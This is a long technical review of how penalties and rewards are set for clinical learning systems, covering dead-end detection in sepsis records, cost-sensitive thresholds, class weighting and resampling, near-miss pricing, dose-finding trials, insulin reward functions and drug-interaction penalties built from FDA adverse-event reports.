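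The reward is −1 when the patient dies and 0 at every other step, with no discounting. Each episode therefore totals either −1 or 0, and the average total is minus the probability of death. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total after giving treatment *a* in state *s*, assuming the best treatment at every later step. Then −Q(s, a) is the lowest probability of death still achievable after the patient receives *a*. In a dead-end, −Q(s, a) equals 1 for every treatment.

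Suppose a large dose of fluid has a 30% chance of putting a patient into a dead-end. If it doesn't, the patient still has a 10% risk of death with the best later care. The large dose then has a −Q of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.37. If a smaller dose has a −Q of 0.10, the large dose adds 27 percentage points of risk. Treatments given inside the dead-end all have the same value, so in theory the blame falls on the last decisions that could have changed the outcome, even if death came days later.

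Fatemi and colleagues turn the value into a cap on how often a policy may choose a treatment:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q(s, a)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses treatment *a* in state *s*. The policy can choose a treatment with an unavoidable 80% risk of death with a probability of at most 20%, and the large dose of fluid with a probability of at most 63%.

The cap is sensible when safer treatments exist, but it causes problems with very sick patients. Suppose the best available treatment carries a 40% risk of death. The cap lets the policy choose it at most 60% of the time, so the policy must give something worse the other 40%. In a dead-end, the cap for every treatment is zero, and no policy can satisfy it because the probabilities must add up to 1. A designer would need to compare each treatment with the best alternative for that patient, or else use the values only as warnings.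 Fatemi and colleagues used them as warnings in their study of patients.

### Sepsis records from one hospital

The study used data on 19,611 patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died, from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital. Fatemi and colleagues divided each stay into four-hour steps. Each step had 25 possible treatments, which combined five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One network condensed the patient's history into a state. A second learned the value described above, and a third learned the chance of recovery from a reward of +1 for patients who left intensive care alive.

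Deaths were rare in the training data. A patient followed for 72 hours contributes 18 steps, at most one of which ends in death. Fatemi and colleagues therefore built each training batch from 62 ordinary steps and two extra drawn from the final steps of patients who died. The networks then train on deaths regularly, but the extra steps can also inflate the estimated risks. If one in ten patients died after a certain treatment in a certain state, and the extra copies made those deaths appear three times as often, the network would train on three deaths in 12 cases, or 25% instead of 10%. Unless the training corrects for this, −Q is no longer a true probability.

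In principle, −Q is 1 in a dead-end, but the networks' estimates are imprecise, so Fatemi and colleagues raised a red flag when the estimated risk of death was at least 25% and the estimated chance of recovery was at most 75%. They flagged a treatment if its own estimates crossed both thresholds, and a state if the median estimates across all 25 treatments did. They chose these thresholds to keep both false positives and false negatives low. A red flag therefore means that the estimated risk is raised, and they caution against reading it as proof of a dead-end.

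The test set contained 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. The percentages below cover those with long enough records at each time.

| Hours before the end of the record | Red flag on treatment, patients who died | Red flag on treatment, survivors | Red flag on state, patients who died | Red flag on state, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
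| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

Survivors outnumbered deaths by more than nine to one, so even a tiny false-positive rate produces a sizable share of the flags. Among 1,000 such patients, the 24-hour rates imply flagged treatments for about 12 who died and five who survived. The 48-hour result rests on no more than eight patients (2.7% of at most 282). Most patients who died had no flag at these times. Even four hours before the end of the record, the red threshold missed 78% of the patients who died.

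These percentages measure how well the flags predict death, but they can't establish that a flagged patient was beyond saving, because nobody knows what another treatment would have done. To investigate whether treatment played a role, Fatemi and colleagues examined records from around the time of the first flag for 74 patients who died and 77 who survived. The estimates began to worsen four to eight hours before the flag, just as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. The two groups had similar severity scores until then, which Fatemi and colleagues take as evidence that the groups were not inherently different and that treatment may have contributed. But similar scores do not rule out differences that the records miss, and doctors may have increased the doses because they saw the patients getting worse.

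The definition of death causes another problem. Fatemi and colleagues count the last entry in a deceased patient's record as the time of death, though it may come hours or days before biological death. They acknowledge that this includes cases in which staff disconnected life support or a patient asked to stop treatment. In one example, the estimates dropped abruptly between two steps. A nurse's note from around that time describes a patient on a ventilator with low blood pressure, and staff waiting for a brother who might choose comfort care. Fatemi and colleagues cite notes like this as confirmation that dead-ends exist. The notes do show that people were losing hope, but a family's decision to stop treatment also makes death more likely.

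Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, examine how deaths after withdrawal of life support can distort a learned treatment policy. They cite studies in which such deaths made up anywhere from 0% to 84% of all intensive-care deaths. MIMIC-III records don't label whether doctors reduced a dose for comfort care or because the patient was recovering.

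Ren and Liao trained a model to imitate doctors' treatment of sepsis, then artificially raised each patient's recorded lactate, a blood marker of shock. Guidelines call for stronger treatment as lactate rises, but the model reduced treatment by about 15% at moderate to high lactate levels. A different model, which was not given earlier treatments as input and had several other safeguards, increased treatment by about 10%. Ren and Liao attribute the first model's behaviour to comfort care, which is plausible, but they could not check this directly because the data had no labels for comfort care.

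They did not test dead-end discovery, but Fatemi's team used the same database and gave extra weight to the last steps before death, when comfort care is most likely. If doctors had stopped vasopressors for dying patients, the networks could learn to associate low doses with death. A designer could reduce the problem by ending each record at the decision to withdraw treatment, if someone recorded when it was made.

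Fatemi and colleagues did not test their method on data from another hospital or ask clinicians to review the treatments it flagged as ones to avoid.

### Averaging the worst outcomes

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) changes the method in two ways. First, it replaces the average outcome with the average of the worst outcomes. For each treatment, the network generates 1,000 possible totals between −1 and 0. If the designer sets the risk level α to 0.1, the program averages only the lowest 100. A smaller α gives a more pessimistic estimate and earlier warnings. Second, it adds a training penalty that lowers the estimates for treatments that rarely appear in the records.

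Killian and colleagues tested the new version on 6,188 sepsis patients, of whom 836 died, from a newer database covering the same Boston hospital. Its warnings came about ten hours earlier than the original method's. The area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of patients who died from survivors, rose from 0.66 to 0.79. This is a 20% relative increase in the AUC, which they describe as a 20% increase in detection, but it doesn't mean that the method identified 20% more of the patients who died.

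The ten-hour figure also warrants some caution. Warnings came earlier for survivors as well as for patients who died, so some of the extra time reflects an alarm that triggers more easily. The AUC is better evidence because it accounts for false alarms at every threshold.

The improvement may not come from attention to the worst outcomes. A real episode totals −1 if the patient dies and 0 if the patient survives. If a treatment carries a 5% risk of death, the worst 10% of outcomes are half deaths and half survivals, so they average −0.5. At a 10% risk or above, they average −1. A perfect estimate would therefore only rescale the probability of death, which cannot raise the AUC. The gain must come from better estimates when data are limited. Consistent with this, either change alone raised the AUC to about 0.77, and the two together raised it to 0.79.

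Killian and colleagues make no causal claims about treatments and say the method needs more validation before clinical use. Their data come from the same hospital as the original study's and overlap with them in time, so their study doesn't externally validate the original method. Searches of preprints in 2026 found no later test of either version, although they would have missed one that appeared only in a medical journal.

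### What each method needs

The two approaches need different labels and make different assumptions about the care that follows a decision.

| | Dividing a stop signal | Dead-end discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Whether an episode became unsafe, and at which step | Whether the patient died or recovered |
| Result | A cost for each step | The lowest achievable risk of death after each treatment |
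| Later care | Whatever usually followed in the records | The best possible treatment at every step |
| Evidence | Simulated driving and a simulated robot arm | Past sepsis records from one hospital |

How each method treats near misses depends largely on what it assumes about later care. Most patients survive a morphine overdose if a nurse gives naloxone promptly. Dead-end discovery assumes the best later treatment, so it would assign the overdose little risk, even on a ward where nurses often notice too late. It is designed to find irreversible decisions, so it is poorly suited to near misses, most of which are errors that somebody reversed. Dividing a stop signal suits near misses better because the label can mark any unsafe event, including one that harmed nobody.

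A designer could replace death in dead-end discovery with another outcome, such as kidney failure. The value would then be the lowest achievable risk of kidney failure. The method would still ignore errors that good later care could correct.

Neither method can learn from incident reports alone, because the reports omit uneventful episodes. If every episode in the training data had the label 1, the sequence model could predict 1 from the start, and the whole penalty would be assigned to the first step. Gelo and colleagues warn of a milder version of this problem, in which data skewed towards unsafe episodes produce overcautious policies. A hospital would have to add uneventful stays from its health records and check that they really were uneventful.

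Both methods can also attribute harm only to factors recorded in the data. Fatemi's team recorded fluids and vasopressors as treatments, so a death caused by a failed pump would count against whichever doses the patient had been receiving. Adding the number of nurses on duty or known equipment faults to the patient's state could help. A policy might then learn that a morphine dose is riskier on an understaffed ward and choose a smaller one there, but the hospital would still have to fix the staffing. If an investigation has traced an event to broken equipment, the designer can exclude that event from the penalties for treatment choices.

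## Cost-sensitive learning and the size of a penalty

If a hospital concludes that a sedative caused a morphine patient's breathing trouble, a designer still has to choose how many points a policy should lose for recommending the sedative. A penalty that is too small won't change the policy's recommendations, and one that is too large can stop it from recommending a useful drug. The theory for setting penalties is simplest for classifiers.

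### The cost matrix and the threshold

Suppose a program monitors patients on morphine and, for each one, either alerts a nurse or stays silent. An unnecessary alert wastes the nurse's time, while silence before a breathing complication could cost a life. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, puts such costs in a matrix, with a row for each prediction and a column for each true condition. If C(i, j) is the cost of predicting *i* when the truth is *j*, the best prediction for patient *x* is the one with the lowest expected cost:

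L(x, i) = Σⱼ P(j | x) C(i, j)

Here P(j | x) is the probability that the patient has condition *j*. The best prediction is not always the most likely one. For example, it can make sense to alert the nurse even though the patient will probably be fine.

With two conditions, the rule reduces to a threshold on the predicted risk. If correct predictions cost nothing, the program should alert whenever the risk exceeds

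p* = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed complication)

If a false alarm has a penalty of 1 and a missed complication a penalty of 19, the program should alert when the risk is above 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%. For a patient with an 8% risk, the expected penalty is 0.92 × 1 = 0.92 for an alert and 0.08 × 19 = 1.52 for silence, so the program should alert. At a 3% risk, the expected penalty is 0.97 for an alert and 0.57 for silence, so it should stay silent. Penalties of 10 and 190 would give the same threshold, because only the ratio matters. This approach arose in medicine independently of computer science, and *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) credits Pauker and Kassirer with introducing it to clinical decision-making. Designers of aircraft collision-avoidance systems face a similar choice when they set the penalty for an unnecessary alert.

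Correct alerts are not really free, and Elkan's full formula allows for that:

p* = (C_FP − C_TN) ÷ (C_FP − C_TN + C_FN − C_TP)

The subscripts stand for a false alarm (FP), correct silence (TN), a missed complication (FN) and a correct alert (TP). Suppose the nurse's visit costs 1 whether or not the patient has a complication. An untreated complication costs 25, and prompt naloxone reduces that to 5. A correct alert then costs 6 (1 + 5), which is 19 less than a missed complication, and the threshold is again 5%. A designer who mistakenly entered zero for the correct alert would get a threshold of 1 ÷ 26, or 3.8%, and send nurses to some patients whose risk did not justify the visit.

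Elkan found a mistake of this kind in the cost matrix of a widely used German credit dataset. The matrix assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same either way. To avoid such errors, Elkan recommends measuring every outcome as a gain or loss relative to the situation before the decision.

The threshold depends on how much treatment reduces the harm, as well as on how severe the harm is. If naloxone reduced the harm only from 25 to 20, a correct alert would cost 21 and the threshold would rise to 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. If naloxone did not reduce the harm at all, then however severe the complication, the program should never alert, because a correct alert would cost 26 and silence would cost 25.

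Some systems can also pass a case to a human. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives thresholds for when they should. In its example, the penalty is 1 for a review, 5 for a false alarm and 20 for a missed case. Without review, the program should decide "yes" when the predicted risk is above 20%. With review, it should decide "no" below 5%, decide "yes" above 80%, and refer everyone in between. The derivation assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that the predicted risks are accurate.

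### Class weights, resampling and distorted risks

Many designers build the costs into training instead of applying them afterwards. With class weights, they multiply the loss on patients who had the complication by 19. This changes the probability that the classifier learns to output. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, derive a formula that, for two classes, becomes

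output = wq ÷ (wq + 1 − q)

where *q* is the true risk and *w* is the weight. With a weight of 19, a patient with a 5% risk gets an output of 50%, and a patient with a 1% risk gets 16%. A program that alerts above 50% therefore makes the same decisions as an unweighted one that alerts above 5%. But a doctor who takes "50%" at face value will badly overestimate the danger. If the hospital later changes its mind about the costs, somebody has to undo the old weight before applying a new one.

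Resampling achieves a similar effect by changing the training records. Designers can delete records of patients without the complication, duplicate records of patients with it, or create artificial records by interpolating between real ones, a method called SMOTE. Elkan proves how much to resample. To get a threshold of 5% from a classifier that normally uses 50%, a designer should multiply the number of patients without the complication by 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 1/19. If 200 of 10,000 patients had a complication, the designer would keep about 516 of the other 9,800.

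Designers often make the two groups the same size instead. Here they would keep 200 uneventful patients, one in 49, which has the same effect as penalizing a missed complication 49 times as heavily as a false alarm. That ratio would result from the complication's rarity rather than from anyone's choice.

Rebalancing also does not produce the better predictions that many designers expect. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained clinical risk models on ten datasets covering 605,842 patients, with and without balancing the groups. They used the AUC to measure how well each model ranked patients by risk, and the Brier score to measure how close its predicted risks were to actual outcomes (the average squared difference, where lower is better). On average, balancing did not improve the AUC, changing it by no more than about 0.01. It worsened the Brier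 score by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method.

In one study, a model predicted death within 48 hours in intensive care, which followed 4.6% of patient-days. Deleting uneventful records to balance the training data lowered the AUC only from 0.89 to 0.88, but worsened the Brier score from 0.034 to 0.155. Predicting a 4.6% risk for every patient would have scored about 0.044. The balanced model could still rank patients well, but its risk estimates were too inaccurate to use with a threshold based on costs.

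Researchers disagree about how easily a designer can repair this damage. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested tree-based classifiers on five public datasets and claims that one recalibration step, which maps the outputs back to observed frequencies, eliminates the damage. But its largest reported reduction in calibration error was 66%, which would leave about a third of the error. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) describes simulations in which recalibration could not always repair the predictions. Andersen and colleagues did not test recalibration thoroughly, and they tried only equal balancing, so a milder adjustment might do less harm.

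Class weights can also make a classifier learn less. Autor and colleagues trained neural networks to identify diseases on chest X-rays, with mistakes on pneumonia weighted 99 to 1. They compared these with networks trained without weights, whose outputs they adjusted afterwards using the formula. They scored both on the weighted loss, which should have favoured the networks trained with weights. Over five runs, the unweighted networks averaged a lower loss (0.749 against 0.805), and even the worst unweighted run beat the best weighted one. Training without weights helped less for other diseases, and for two of them the final diagnoses were no more accurate.

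Autor and colleagues explain that a heavy weight shrinks the differences between the model's outputs for different patients. With a weight of 99, the best output is 92% for a patient with a 10% risk and 99% for a patient with a 50% risk. Learning to tell these patients apart barely lowers the loss, so the model gets little better at it during training. They concede that weighting might help where the early learning is very easy.

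The evidence mostly supports Elkan's original advice to train on the data as they are, then apply the costs to the predicted probabilities. That only works if the probabilities are accurate, as *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns. A treatment policy usually can't leave the costs until after training, because it is trained by estimating future rewards, which include the penalties.

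### Penalizing an action instead of an error

A cost-sensitive classifier loses points for being wrong, whereas a policy with a penalty on an action loses points whenever it chooses that action, even if the choice was right. In the morphine example, suppose a designer adds a 3-point penalty to every alert, correct or not. A false alarm now loses 4 points and a correct alert loses 9, while the penalty for silence stays the same. The threshold for alerting rises from 1 ÷ 20, or 5%, to 4 ÷ 20, or 20%. Each added point raises the threshold by five percentage points, so an added penalty of 19 would raise it to 100%, and the program would never score better by alerting.

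A moderate penalty on a drug likewise raises the expected benefit needed before the policy recommends it. This is sensible if the rest of the score ignores the drug's harms, but if the score already subtracts points for the injuries the drug causes, the penalty counts them twice. A penalty's size also means little by itself, because the 30 points used in retraining the AI Clinician could be huge in one score and trivial in another.

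Checking whether a penalty was right is harder for an action than for a classifier's error. When a classifier reads an old X-ray, doctors can establish later whether the patient had pneumonia, and the answer doesn't depend on what the classifier predicted. When a patient receives the sedative, nobody sees how the same patient would have fared without it, so half of the comparison that the penalty depends on is always missing. Even an alert creates this problem once nurses respond to it. If a nurse arrives in time to prevent the complication, a useful alert may look like a false alarm in the record.

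Actions also affect the patient's later condition. A dose of insulin, for example, changes glucose for hours. Sarkar (2026), in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, points out that small dosing errors can build up, because each one leads to a patient state that the training examples covered less well. The designer therefore has to set a penalty that reflects an action's consequences over time and any chance to correct it.

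### Pricing a near miss

A designer can set the penalty for a near miss by multiplying the chance that such an event causes harm by the penalty for that harm. For example, suppose that 2% of the errors in which someone types "daily" instead of "weekly" for methotrexate injure a patient. If the penalty for the injury is 500 on a scale where the penalty for an unnecessary nurse visit is 1, the penalty for each error is 0.02 × 500, or 10.

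This penalty applies to every error of that kind, including the ones that injure someone. Among 1,000 such errors, 20 would cause an injury. A penalty of 10 per error totals 10,000, as does a penalty of 500 per injury. If a designer penalized each injury by 500 and also each of the 980 near misses by 10, the total would be 19,800, almost twice the expected harm.

Penalizing near misses gives the system more to learn from. A hospital that recorded 50 of these typing errors would expect only one injury and might easily see none. A penalty based on injuries would be zero or 500, depending on luck, while a penalty based on the errors would total 500 either way. But that total depends on the 2% chance of injury, which is usually the less certain of the two numbers. If the true chance were 0.5%, the penalty for each error should be 2.5, and if it were 5%, the penalty should be 25.

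### Weakness or working defence

The 2% chance of injury also depends on whether anyone checks the order. If the pharmacist misses 4% of these errors and half of the missed errors injure the patient, the chance is 0.04 × 0.5, or 2%. On an understaffed night when the pharmacist misses 20%, the chance of injury rises to 10% and the penalty to 50. Without a pharmacist, the penalty would be 250.

The same intercepted error is evidence both that the typing step is dangerous and that the pharmacist's check works. As'ad's framework for managers tends to support the second reading when near misses rise while harm stays flat or falls. A designer who agrees would set the penalty at 10, while one who distrusts the check might set it close to 250.

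Experiments suggest that near misses reassure people too much. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to judge the manager of a space mission. Participants rated a manager whose mission had escaped disaster by luck about as favourably as one who had made the same decisions and succeeded without a near miss. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through dangerous weather. Those who learned that the rover had survived earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive.

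Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin later found that people became more cautious when the description of a near miss showed how close disaster had come, and less cautious when it showed only that no disaster had happened. A hospital that asks staff to estimate the chance of harm could therefore get a lower figure for "the pharmacist caught the error" than for "the patient nearly took seven times the dose". These experiments did not involve learning systems, but any penalty based on human estimates could have the same bias.

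A designer who wants to predict harm on a real ward can reasonably count the pharmacist's protection. The penalty should then also include the pharmacist's time, and should be based on the share of errors the pharmacist would miss once the system was running. A low penalty may allow the system to make more errors, and a busier pharmacist may catch a smaller share of them. If the number of errors doubled and the share missed rose from 4% to 8%, injuries would increase fourfold. The designer cannot count luck as a safeguard, as when a patient is protected only because they happen to remember the word "weekly".

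Incident reports are a poor way to estimate the share of errors that pharmacists miss. They can report only the errors they catch, and an overlooked error that injures nobody may leave no report. A hospital could test the pharmacists' check directly by auditing a sample of approved orders.

### Severity scales and who chooses the values

The other factor in the size of the penalty is the severity of the harm. Hospitals already grade harm, but mainly to sort events for review. For example, the index of the US National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention runs from A to I. Category B is an error that did not reach the patient, E is temporary harm that needed treatment, and I is a death.

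These letters rank outcomes but don't show how much worse one is than another. If a designer numbered them from 1 to 9 and used the numbers as penalties, a death would carry 9 points and an intercepted error 2, so five intercepted errors would outweigh a death. Verhoef and Lu's penalties for aggressive incidents don't produce a result that absurd, but they still treat four incidents of damage to objects as equal to one attack on a person.

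A scale of actual outcomes also doesn't distinguish near misses by the harm they could have caused. An intercepted tenfold overdose of morphine and an intercepted vitamin error can both fall into category B. To set penalties for them, a designer needs to know how bad the result would have been if nobody had intervened.

Choosing penalty values is partly an ethical decision, and people could reasonably disagree about it. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses two existing reward functions for the same insulin task. One prioritizes reducing health risks, and the other prioritizes reducing treatment costs and the risk of death. A policy trained on the second might allow more non-fatal harm to save money, and patients and insurers could view that trade-off very differently.

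One way to obtain values is to ask people to choose between outcomes. Someone who finds one missed complication exactly as bad as 19 false alarms has supplied the ratio in the morphine example. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automate this process. Language models first propose a short list of things to measure, such as time spent with low glucose. A program then makes up pairs of treatment courses with different amounts of each, and somebody chooses the better one. One version of the method assumes that the chance of choosing A over B is

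P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The method searches for weights that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. For example, if people choose A over B 73% of the time, A should score about one point higher.

The method has so far learned only from simulated choices, made either by a known reward function or by a language model reading a written description of the goals. In the version of the insulin task that prioritised health, the learned rewards ranked simulated treatment courses much as the intended rewards did, with an average correlation of 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement). The correlation was only 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward directly from the same description. The researchers did not ask any patients or clinicians, and they acknowledge that people may find it hard to judge imaginary courses of treatment, some of which may be physically impossible.

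### A toxicity penalty in dose-finding trials

A simulation of early cancer-drug trials shows the benefits and drawbacks a penalty can have. These trials are meant to find the highest dose with acceptable side effects. In *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, Yuan (2026) trained a policy to decide after every three patients whether to raise, lower or keep the dose. The simulated trials had four to ten possible doses and up to six patients per dose. At the end, a fixed statistical rule chose the dose to recommend.

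The policy scored +1 for a correct recommendation and −1 for a wrong one. It lost 0.05 points for each dose-limiting toxicity, a side effect serious enough to count against raising the dose. Yuan also trained a version without the toxicity penalty and compared both versions with four conventional designs. The ranges for the learned policies cover two training speeds, with results at each speed averaged over five runs.

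| | With penalty | Without penalty | Conventional designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose selected | 56.1–56.8% | 59.5–60.5% | 58.8–59.6% |
| Mean toxicities per trial | 6.51–6.97 | 9.06–9.77 | 8.15–8.42 |
| Patients given unsafe doses | 17.7–19.1% | 31.6–35.8% | 27.1–29.3% |
| False stops | 2.1–3.5% | 0.4–0.8% | 0.7–0.8% |

The penalty reduced the share of patients on unsafe doses by about 40–50%. It also made the policy less accurate and more likely to stop a trial at the lowest dose when an acceptable dose existed. This is probably because a cautious policy tries fewer high doses, and the final rule can't recommend a dose that no patient has received. Yuan did not measure how often the right dose went untried, so it is unknown how much of the loss this explains.

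Whether 0.05 is a good penalty for each toxicity depends on how much a correct recommendation is worth. A correct recommendation scores 2 points more than a wrong one, as much as avoiding 40 toxicities. The policy avoided 96 toxicities for each correct recommendation lost at one training speed and about 56 at the other. Both figures are above 40, so the tradeoff is worthwhile by the policy's own score. But a wrong dose can harm many more patients in later trials, either by being toxic or by being too weak to treat their cancer, and the score doesn't count those patients separately.

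The same penalty can also produce different behaviour under different training settings. With the penalty held at 0.05, Yuan increased the number of simulated trials in each training batch from 256 to 1,024, and mean toxicities fell from 6.63 to 5.80 while false stops rose from 2.6% to 4.4%. Yuan concludes that designers should set the penalty against an explicit standard of safety or usefulness instead of choosing the value that gives the highest total score. A designer could decide in advance how many false stops are acceptable and adjust the penalty until the policy meets that limit.

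### Penalties on blood glucose

Insulin policies offer a different kind of test, because researchers have priced the same outcome in several ways. Glucose normally stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL in well-controlled diabetes. Very low glucose can cause seizures or death within hours, while high glucose usually does its damage more slowly. A widely used risk function, which Sarkar attributes to Kovatchev, first transforms the glucose level *g*:

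f(g) = 1.509 × [(ln g)^1.084 − 5.381]

The risk, 10 × f(g)², is close to zero at 112 mg/dL and rises on both sides. Readings of 70 and 180 have about the same risk (7.7), as do 50 and 250 (22.4), so falling 20 mg/dL below the normal range carries about the same risk as rising 70 above it. At 40, the risk is 36. Because the function is graded, it can give a policy an early signal that glucose is drifting down, long before the patient is in serious danger.

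In *GUIDE*, Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues (2026) use straight lines instead. Their score subtracts 7 points for every mg/dL below 70 and 2 points for every mg/dL above 180, and gives up to 100 points for readings in between. Readings of 50 and 250 also happen to score the same, −140. They note that researchers have no generally accepted reward for diabetes.

Frost and Harris (2026), in *Insulin4RL*, start from the same transformation as Sarkar, for a dataset of 376,310 insulin decisions in intensive care, but their reward is

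R = max(0.051 − 0.1 × f(g)², 0.51 − f(g)²)

Frost and Harris say they aim to penalize high and low glucose heavily. But once glucose leaves a band of roughly 77 to 165 mg/dL, the maximum in their reward function makes the reward fall only a tenth as fast as it would without it. A steady reading of 70 scores −0.03, while an even chance of 112 or 40 averages about +0.10, because the ideal reading more than offsets the dangerous one. The gamble therefore scores higher than the steady 70 under this reward, although the steady 70 scores better under the original risk function. Frost and Harris used the reward to demonstrate their dataset and did not test it on patients, but it shows that the shape of a penalty can matter as much as its size.

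Sarkar's controller keeps the graded risk function for ordinary readings and adds a large fixed penalty for very low ones. Every five minutes, it receives 10 × (100 − risk) points, up to 1,000. If glucose falls to 39 or below, it receives −15,000 instead. The losses below, calculated from the published formulas, show how much each design penalizes a very low reading relative to the best possible reading.

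| Design | Points lost at 250 mg/dL | Points lost at 39 mg/dL | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original risk function | 22.4 | 38.2 | 1.7 |
| Khamesian and colleagues | 240 | 317 | 1.3 |
| Frost and Harris | 0.68 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| Sarkar | 224 | 16,000 | 71 |

Sarkar argues that the −15,000 penalty forces the policy to dose very conservatively when glucose is falling and plenty of insulin is still active. This is to be expected, since another dose then could easily push glucose low enough to trigger the penalty. The policy should withhold insulin to avoid a single reading of 39, even if glucose then stays high for several hours.

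Even so, a penalty of −15,000 does not rule out risky doses. The controller loses about 2,700 points for an hour at 250 mg/dL. If a dose would prevent that hour but might cause one reading of 39, giving it raises the expected score as long as the chance of the low reading is below about 17%, ignoring any discount on later rewards. Few doctors would accept that risk. If the simulated day ended at the low reading, with 12 hours of good control still to come, the controller would also lose up to 144,000 points in future rewards. The acceptable chance would then fall below 2%. How a designer handles the end of an episode can therefore matter more than the penalty.

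The controller trained with this reward did not dose especially safely. Its failure rate, where failure meant glucose below 40 or above 600, was 2.79% in simulated adults and 4.93% in simulated adolescents. Simulated conventional insulin treatment had rates of 0.35% and zero, although it had the advantage of knowing about meals in advance. The adolescents also had more high-glucose risk under the learned controller, possibly because it withheld too much insulin or reacted too slowly to unexpected meals. Sarkar did not train a version with a smaller penalty, so the effect of the −15,000 penalty remains unmeasured.

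Very large penalties can also disrupt training. Many programs learn to predict future rewards by minimising squared errors, so one error of 15,000 counts as much as about 4,500 errors of 224. A few severe lows can dominate what the program learns about everything else. Partly for this reason, Khamesian and colleagues limit the size of their additional behavioural rewards and penalties. They also divide the total reward by 1,000 during training. Dividing everything by the same number keeps the calculations stable and, as Elkan showed for cost matrices, does not change which action is best.

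Sarkar's final design supplements the penalty with fixed rules. Language models trained to imitate the controller propose each dose, and a separate program applies the rules, cutting any dose that would leave too much insulin active and blocking all extra insulin when glucose is low and falling quickly. Failure rates with the better of the two language models were 1.60% in adults and 1.48% in adolescents. Sarkar credits the language models with smoothing out extreme doses, but the fixed rules may deserve some of the credit.

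## Penalties for unsafe drug combinations and unsafe advice

Designers of programs that recommend drug combinations have to decide in advance which pairs to penalize, because a bad interaction may give no warning like the glucose readings that an insulin controller can learn from every few minutes. Several have taken their list of dangerous pairs from a national collection of adverse-event reports, so every step from reports of harm to a training loss has been published.

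### From FDA reports to flagged pairs

Doctors, patients and drug companies report suspected side effects to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Each report lists the drugs a patient took and what went wrong. In March 2026 the FDA began moving the reports from an older database, FAERS, into a single platform that the agency says will publish them in real time instead of quarterly.

TWOSIDES, a database first published in 2012, lists pairs of drugs that appear in these reports with a side effect more often than expected. Tatonetti Lab's *Off-label and polypharmacy side effect databases* counts 868,221 associations between 59,220 drug pairs and 1,301 adverse events, limited to those that neither drug clearly explains alone. Later versions differ. *Robust prediction of drug combination side effects in realistic settings* counts 63,473 pairs and uses two versions, one with reports up to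 2009 and the other up to 2014. A recommender's penalties therefore depend on which version its designer used.

TWOSIDES measures each association with the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). Suppose FDA has these reports about drugs A and B:

| | Reports of bleeding | Reports of other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients taking A and B | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| Patients taking A without B | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

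Bleeding appears in 3% of the reports about the pair and 1% of the reports about A without B:

PRR = (30 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (100 ÷ 10,000) = 3

This does not mean that adding B triples the risk of bleeding, because the totals count reports, not patients, and leave out everyone who took the drugs without trouble. If news coverage prompted another 2,000 reports of nausea from patients taking both drugs, bleeding would fall to 30 of 3,000 reports and the PRR would drop to 1, although just as many patients had bled. Duplicates also distort the ratio. If 10 of the 30 bleeding reports repeated cases already on file, the correct PRR would be about 2.

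FDA says that its adverse event data contain duplicate reports and cannot be used to calculate how often an event occurs. Reporters do not have to prove that the drug caused the event. Patients who take both drugs may also be sicker than patients who take one, or may be taking a third drug that causes the bleeding. TWOSIDES partly corrects for these differences by comparing reports that list similar other drugs and similar reasons for treatment. In tests on single drugs, the correction removed only 57% of the false associations caused by the patient's disease and 49% of those caused by other drugs.

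For these reasons, *Data-driven prediction of adverse drug reactions induced by drug-drug interactions* warns against treating TWOSIDES associations as causal. Some researchers use only drug pairs with extreme PRRs. *Machine learning liver-injuring drug interactions with non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs)* used pairs with a PRR of at least 5 as positive examples and pairs with a PRR below 1 as negative examples, which leaves out pairs like A and B.

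### The interaction loss

In *SafeDrug*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) used TWOSIDES to build a penalty for a program that recommends drugs to hospital patients. They kept 40 severe types of side effect and grouped individual drugs into 131 classes, which left 448 flagged pairs, about 5% of the 8,515 possible pairs of classes.

Grouping drugs by class loses information. Warfarin and heparin are both antithrombotic agents, so a flag based on reports about one also applies to the other. The flag is binary, so it doesn't distinguish a PRR of 3 from a PRR of 30. The program also ignores doses, so a combination that is dangerous only at a high dose is flagged at a low one too.

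SafeDrug uses a patient's diagnoses and procedures, along with the drugs' molecular structures, to score each drug class between 0 and 1, and it recommends every class that scores above 0.5. Yang and colleagues trained it on records of 6,350 patients from MIMIC-III, the intensive-care database that Fatemi's team used for sepsis. The main part of the loss rewards agreement with doctors' prescriptions. Those prescriptions contain flagged pairs, so a program trained only to agree with them would learn to recommend flagged pairs too.

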